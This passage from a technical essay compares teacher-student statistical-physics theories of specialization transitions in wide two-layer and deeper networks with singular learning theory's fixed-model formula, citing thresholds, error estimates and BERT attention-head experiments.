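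*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to two-layer networks with d inputs and k hidden units, where k is proportional to d. A teacher network with random weights produces noisy outputs. A student network with the same architecture and the correct prior learns from n examples, where n and the number of weights are both proportional to d².

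With little data, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, which amount to the best quadratic approximation of the teacher. This phase is called universal because the error doesn't depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's weights. With more data, the student specializes, meaning that its individual hidden units align with individual hidden units of the teacher. The researchers calculate a free energy for each solution and place the switch where the two free energies are equal, as we did for two phases of a fixed model.

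For ReLU units, normally distributed weights, k = d/2 and a noise variance of 0.1, the switch comes at n/d² = 5.54. With 150 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples for 11,250 weights in the hidden layer, or 11 per weight. From their equations, we estimate that the mean squared error in excess of the noise falls from about 0.018 to about 0.011 at the switch, a drop of roughly 40%. Some of the error before the switch would remain even if the student learned the quadratic approximation perfectly, because the part of the teacher's output that the approximation leaves out has a variance of 0.011.

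This drop is only about 0.03 nats per example, which helps explain why the switch needs so many examples. For an average sample, the transition window would be about 140 examples wide, or 0.1% of the critical sample size, compared with 40% for the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

The predicted errors agreed well in both phases with those of Monte Carlo samples from the posterior of networks with 150 inputs. But this is better evidence for the errors within each phase than for the position of the switch. For the ReLU network, the sampler reached the specialized solution only if it started near the teacher's weights. In the experiments with binary weights, samplers that started there stayed on the specialized solution even below the threshold, where it is metastable. The threshold therefore depends on the calculated free energies, which come from the replica method and an unproved assumption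 that the outputs are jointly Gaussian. For some targets, standard training methods that found the specialized solution took time that grew exponentially with d.

Two later papers by the same group describe sequences of switches. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) shows that if the teacher's hidden units contribute unequally to its output, the student learns the strongest ones first. If all contribute equally, almost all the student's units specialize together. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds that specialization in deeper networks spreads from the first layers to the last, and that deeper targets need more data.

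The error does not always jump when the model grows with the data. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) analyses a network whose error stays on a plateau up to a critical ratio and then decreases linearly. The hidden units begin to specialize at that ratio, with no competing solutions and no metastability.

### Which description suits a real network

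In both theories, the posterior favours the phase with the lowest free energy, features that reduce the loss most for their complexity tend to appear first, and some phases never dominate. When the switch is first-order in either theory, an algorithm can remain in the old phase long after the posterior has switched. But the numerical thresholds don't carry over from one theory to the other, and neither does the sharpness of the switch, which requires a penalty that grows with the size of the model.

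Barbier, Camilli and colleagues argue in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that large language models are closer to the proportional case, because developers who want to make the best use of computing power increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate. The fixed-model formula requires enough data to determine every constrained direction more tightly than the prior does. Rubin and colleagues trained a network with 105,000 first-layer weights on 3,000 examples. Near a good fit, each label can constrain at most about one direction, so the prior still governed most directions. In such a network, the terms that the formula treats as a constant matter as much as λ log n.

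The proportional theory has exact or nearly exact answers only for particular architectures, usually with random inputs and a teacher of a known kind. Nobody can yet apply it to an arbitrary trained network, whereas we can at least estimate the losses and learning coefficients that the fixed-model formula needs. Many switches may also involve only a small part of a network. If the two phases use the remaining parameters in the same way, most of the penalty cancels when we compare them, and the fixed-model formula may work even though n is not large compared with the total number of parameters. This cancellation is an assumption that has to be checked in each case.

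Experiments on real networks have not settled the matter. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) reports experiments with small BERT language models trained on fixed data sets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared over a fairly narrow range of data set sizes, along with abrupt changes in the learning curves. The researchers also derived true phase transitions for a simplified attention model, which learns stronger features before weaker ones at critical ratios of examples to input dimension. The resemblance to BERT is qualitative, since they did not calculate a threshold for BERT. They also selected each model by its validation loss instead of sampling a posterior.

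A more direct test would measure the critical sample size at several network widths while keeping the task the same. In the teacher-student theories, the target grows with the student, so the critical sample size grows too. In singular learning theory, extra parameters that the solution doesn't need may add little to λ, so the critical sample size could stay almost the same. The measurements would show which description is closer for that task.
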